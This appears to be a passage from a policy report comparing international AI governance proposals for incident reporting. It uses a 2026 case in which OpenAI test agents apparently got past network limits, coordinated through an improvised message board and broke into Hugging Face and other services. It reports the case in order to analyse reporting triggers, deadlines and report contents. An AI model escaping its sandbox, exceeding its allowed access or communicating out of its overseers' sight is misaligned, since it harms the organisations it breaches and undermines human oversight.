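| GAIO (2023) | An OpenAI employee, possibly from late May | Purpose, uses, consequences, metadata | A list of who must file, and when |
| GAIO, expanded version | The same employee, or either company from mid-July | The same | The same |
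| UN interim report, World AI Cooperation Organization, IAIA (2026) | Not settled | Not settled | A reporter and a trigger |
| Venice statement | The American authority, if it knew | Not settled | A definition of an incident |
| US–China channel | The American government, probably after 20 July | Not settled | A definition of a serious incident |
| IAIA (2021) | A government, from about 16 July, if it feared harm abroad | Not settled | A list of contents, and a right for victims to report |
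| UN final report | Nobody, since the breach did not overwhelm a state agency | None | A lower trigger |
| Athens report | A national authority, if it knew and saw effects in several countries | OECD criteria | A rule on who must send the message |
| Singapore's pilot | Hugging Face, voluntarily, by about 16 July | Details agreed in advance | A way to obtain OpenAI's logs |

None of the designs guarantees that the incident would be reported. Singapore's pilot comes closest, because a victim could file a report without knowing whose agent was responsible. Chesterman's clearinghouse for rogue systems would suit the case nearly as well, but a government would have to send it the information.

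The "nobody" in the MIRI row applies only to models that already existed when the treaty came into force. If the treaty had come into force before OpenAI trained the models, it would very probably have banned them, and there would have been no breach to report.

Even with a lower trigger, the UN's voluntary exchange would have failed because of its timing. According to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The break-in happened a few days later, so governments might have waited months to discuss it.

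Only a rule on near misses could have brought an official warning before the agents reached Hugging Face, and its wording would have mattered a great deal. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes an alert from a monitoring tool on 27 June. Staff traced it to agents using the improvised message board and decided that the test did not need to stop. Having just made that decision, they were unlikely to report the event as a near disaster, so a trigger based on their judgment of the probability of serious harm would probably have failed. A factual trigger, such as any agent getting past a limit on its network access, would have left them less discretion.

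The reporting deadline would have mattered as much. If the alert had been reportable, New York's coming 72-hour rule would have required a report by 30 June, and the five-day limit in the EU's code of practice would have required one by 2 July. California's 15-day limit would have allowed OpenAI to wait until 12 July, when the agents were already inside Hugging Face. An institution that had received a report in June could also have questioned OpenAI as soon as Hugging Face disclosed the breach, four days before OpenAI made the connection itself.

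An early report would have been incomplete, however. OpenAI disclosed in its August technical account that the agents had also reached a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud computing company, and a user's account on another service. None of the 17 designs requires a follow-up report, where such discoveries would normally appear.

The contents of a report matter too. In July, Arnold and Llerena listed questions that the public accounts left unanswered, including how strong the test's barriers were, what instructions the agents received, and whether OpenAI had seen similar events before. Answering the last question would have revealed the June alert. Neither version of the GAIO includes that question in its list of report contents, although the list is the longest that any of the designers wrote themselves.

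The AI Incident Database suggests what an observatory could have assembled from public sources. Entry 1604 links 12 reports, dates the incident to 11 July and lists one of the systems as an unidentified pre-release OpenAI model. That is the date of the break-in, but the trouble began earlier.

### Why the incident functions are so thin

Brevity may explain why many of these texts include little on incident monitoring, but it doesn't explain the same gap in the longest designs. The Geotechnology Stability Board comes from a magazine essay, the 2026 IAIA from a newspaper article and the Venice plan from a short statement. Ho and colleagues had four institutions to describe in one paper. The longest designs, however, had room for an incident clause. The IAIO plan gives thresholds for three kinds of licence, Belfield describes his agency in five phases, and the MIRI draft allows 36 hours for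 acknowledging a suspicion, yet all three are marked "absent".

Another possibility is that designers in 2023 had few severe frontier incidents to think about. The dates fit this explanation fairly well. Of the six designs from that year, four are "absent" and two "named only". Of the five from 2026, three are "named only" and two "partly specified". Part of this pattern comes from the selection, since several of the 2026 proposals were included because they respond to incidents. Chesterman's plan also fits the explanation poorly, since he wrote it in 2021, when there were even fewer incidents to consider, and it has more detail than anything in the sample from 2023. The idea was also available in 2023, since *Frontier AI Regulation* recommended incident reports to national governments.

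The institutions that a proposal borrows from predict its grade better than its length or date does. The Governance Organization, the IAIO, the 2024 IAIA and the MIRI draft take most of their machinery from inspection, certification and arms control, and all four are "absent". Chesterman also looked at the nuclear notification convention and the trafficking database, and the expanded GAIO proposal draws on the AI Incident Database. Both are "partly specified". The Commission on Frontier AI and the Geotechnology Stability Board are exceptions, since they copy a scientific panel and a financial body but are still "absent". The choice of models may also be an effect rather than a cause, since someone who already cares about incidents will look for institutions that collect them.

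Fear of leaking secrets partly explains the IAIO's silence. Its designers wanted a firewall between companies and the international staff. Ho and colleagues similarly worried that inspections could give state secrets to adversaries. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), which gathers the views of 23 experts on reporting security incidents involving AI agents, shows why this fear is reasonable. A full description of an agent can include its memory, code, permissions and messages, and the experts warned that reports could leak and that attackers could target the reporting system itself.

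Secrecy cannot explain why the MIRI draft does not require accident reports, since the draft would let American and Chinese inspectors see all of a company's training code. In the other designs, secrecy is a reason to restrict what a report contains and who reads it, as the IAEA's reporting system for nuclear power plants does.

The remaining possible explanation is that the proposals rely on national regulators. The Venice statement and the Athens report support this, since both expect national authorities to set up incident reporting and an international body to connect them. The explanation fits the IAIO proposal less well. Companies would deal only with their own governments, but the proposed national rules do not include incident reporting, as they should if incidents had been left to those governments. Belfield's four groups of national requirements also omit it, covering only training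 plans, security, data centres and safety tests. The explanation does not fit the MIRI draft at all, because its inspectors would deal with developers directly.

### What national rules already contain

Designs that depend on national reports can work only if countries collect them. The World Internet Conference, an international organization based in China, examined this in November 2026 as part of a comparison of 24 countries. Researchers checked laws, official announcements and other public documents up to the end of August against 22 indicators, including one on incident reporting and the sharing of near misses. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-wrote the IAIO plan, is one of the project's three leaders.

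To count as having "relatively stable arrangements" on that indicator, a country needs three things:

- an official channel for reporting AI incidents
- a legal duty to report them
- a published record, since 2024, of officials receiving or handling a specific case

About a quarter of the countries (roughly six) qualified. Fewer than 30% had comparable arrangements for notifying other countries of risks, sharing cases and holding joint exercises. About two-thirds had stable arrangements for monitoring risk signals, and more than half took part in international AI bodies and standards work. Governments seem much more willing to attend meetings about AI risks than to share information about incidents with each other.

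Even the figure of a quarter depends on some lenient criteria. A country can qualify without covering near misses, despite the indicator's name. It can even reach the top tier without covering them if it forwards reports between institutions and has responded officially to incidents in public databases. EU regulations count for France, Germany and Italy, so one law can improve all three countries' results. The figure could also be too low, because the researchers treat a lack of evidence as a "no" and may have missed arrangements that governments did not publish.

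Which countries report to an international body matters more than how many do. Reports from the United States, China and the EU would cover most frontier developers, while reports from 20 other countries would mainly describe harm to users.

The comparison records whether rules exist, not how precise they are. The most advanced laws are far more detailed than the international designs. The EU, California and New York all specify who must report which incidents, and by when. They are less specific about what a report must contain, and Sidhu and colleagues found no standard template that regulators share. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep logs, which companies must retain for at least six months. But as Pustozerova and colleagues point out, the Act does not list log fields for an agent's use of tools, changes to its memory or the tasks it hands to other agents.

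Someone designing an international institution could therefore use existing law's rules on who must report an incident and by when, but would have to choose a better trigger for reporting and write most of the report form.

### Was it sensible to stay vague?

A designer in 2023 had good reasons to put off the details. Sidhu and colleagues note that the OECD still called "AI incident" an "emerging term" in 2024. They also warn that categories can become outdated. If a scheme sorts incidents by technology and predates the transformer, the design behind today's language models, most new cases end up under "other".

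AI agents could have quickly made a standard incident form outdated. A report on an older system might need only the user's input and the system's output. An agent may take thousands of steps, so investigators need to know which tools it used, what it stored in memory and which other agents it contacted. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events after its breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), and a standard form from 2023 would probably have had no good place for them.

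Governments can also copy early definitions before anyone has tested them, as New York and Illinois did with California's high threshold. A treaty with the same flaw would be harder to correct than a state law.

Lawmakers can draft a rule and revise it later, as New York has done. An earlier version of its law tied safety incidents to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage, and lawmakers replaced this with California's wording. California's definition has serious faults, but a threshold of 100 casualties is worse. Arnold and Llerena would make such changes routine by letting regulators adjust the reporting triggers as they learn which events are informative. An international agreement could do something similar by putting the duty to report in the treaty and the details in an annex that members can amend more easily. The World Internet Conference suggests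 controlled pilots to test reporting and response procedures and inform later rules.

The designers writing in 2023 also accepted the risk that other parts of their work would become outdated. Trager and colleagues set a numerical licensing threshold even though they expected regulators to change it. They could have treated incident triggers the same way.

 

The triggers and report fields in an incident scheme also go out of date sooner than other parts because they depend on what AI systems can do, so it was reasonable to leave them loose in 2023. Rules on who reports, how soon, and whether a second report must follow depend much less on the technology. The duty in the 1986 nuclear convention to give notice "forthwith" did not need rewriting whenever engineers designed a new reactor. Yet all 17 designs leave out deadlines and follow-up, including the five from 2026, when both could have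 been copied from laws already in force.
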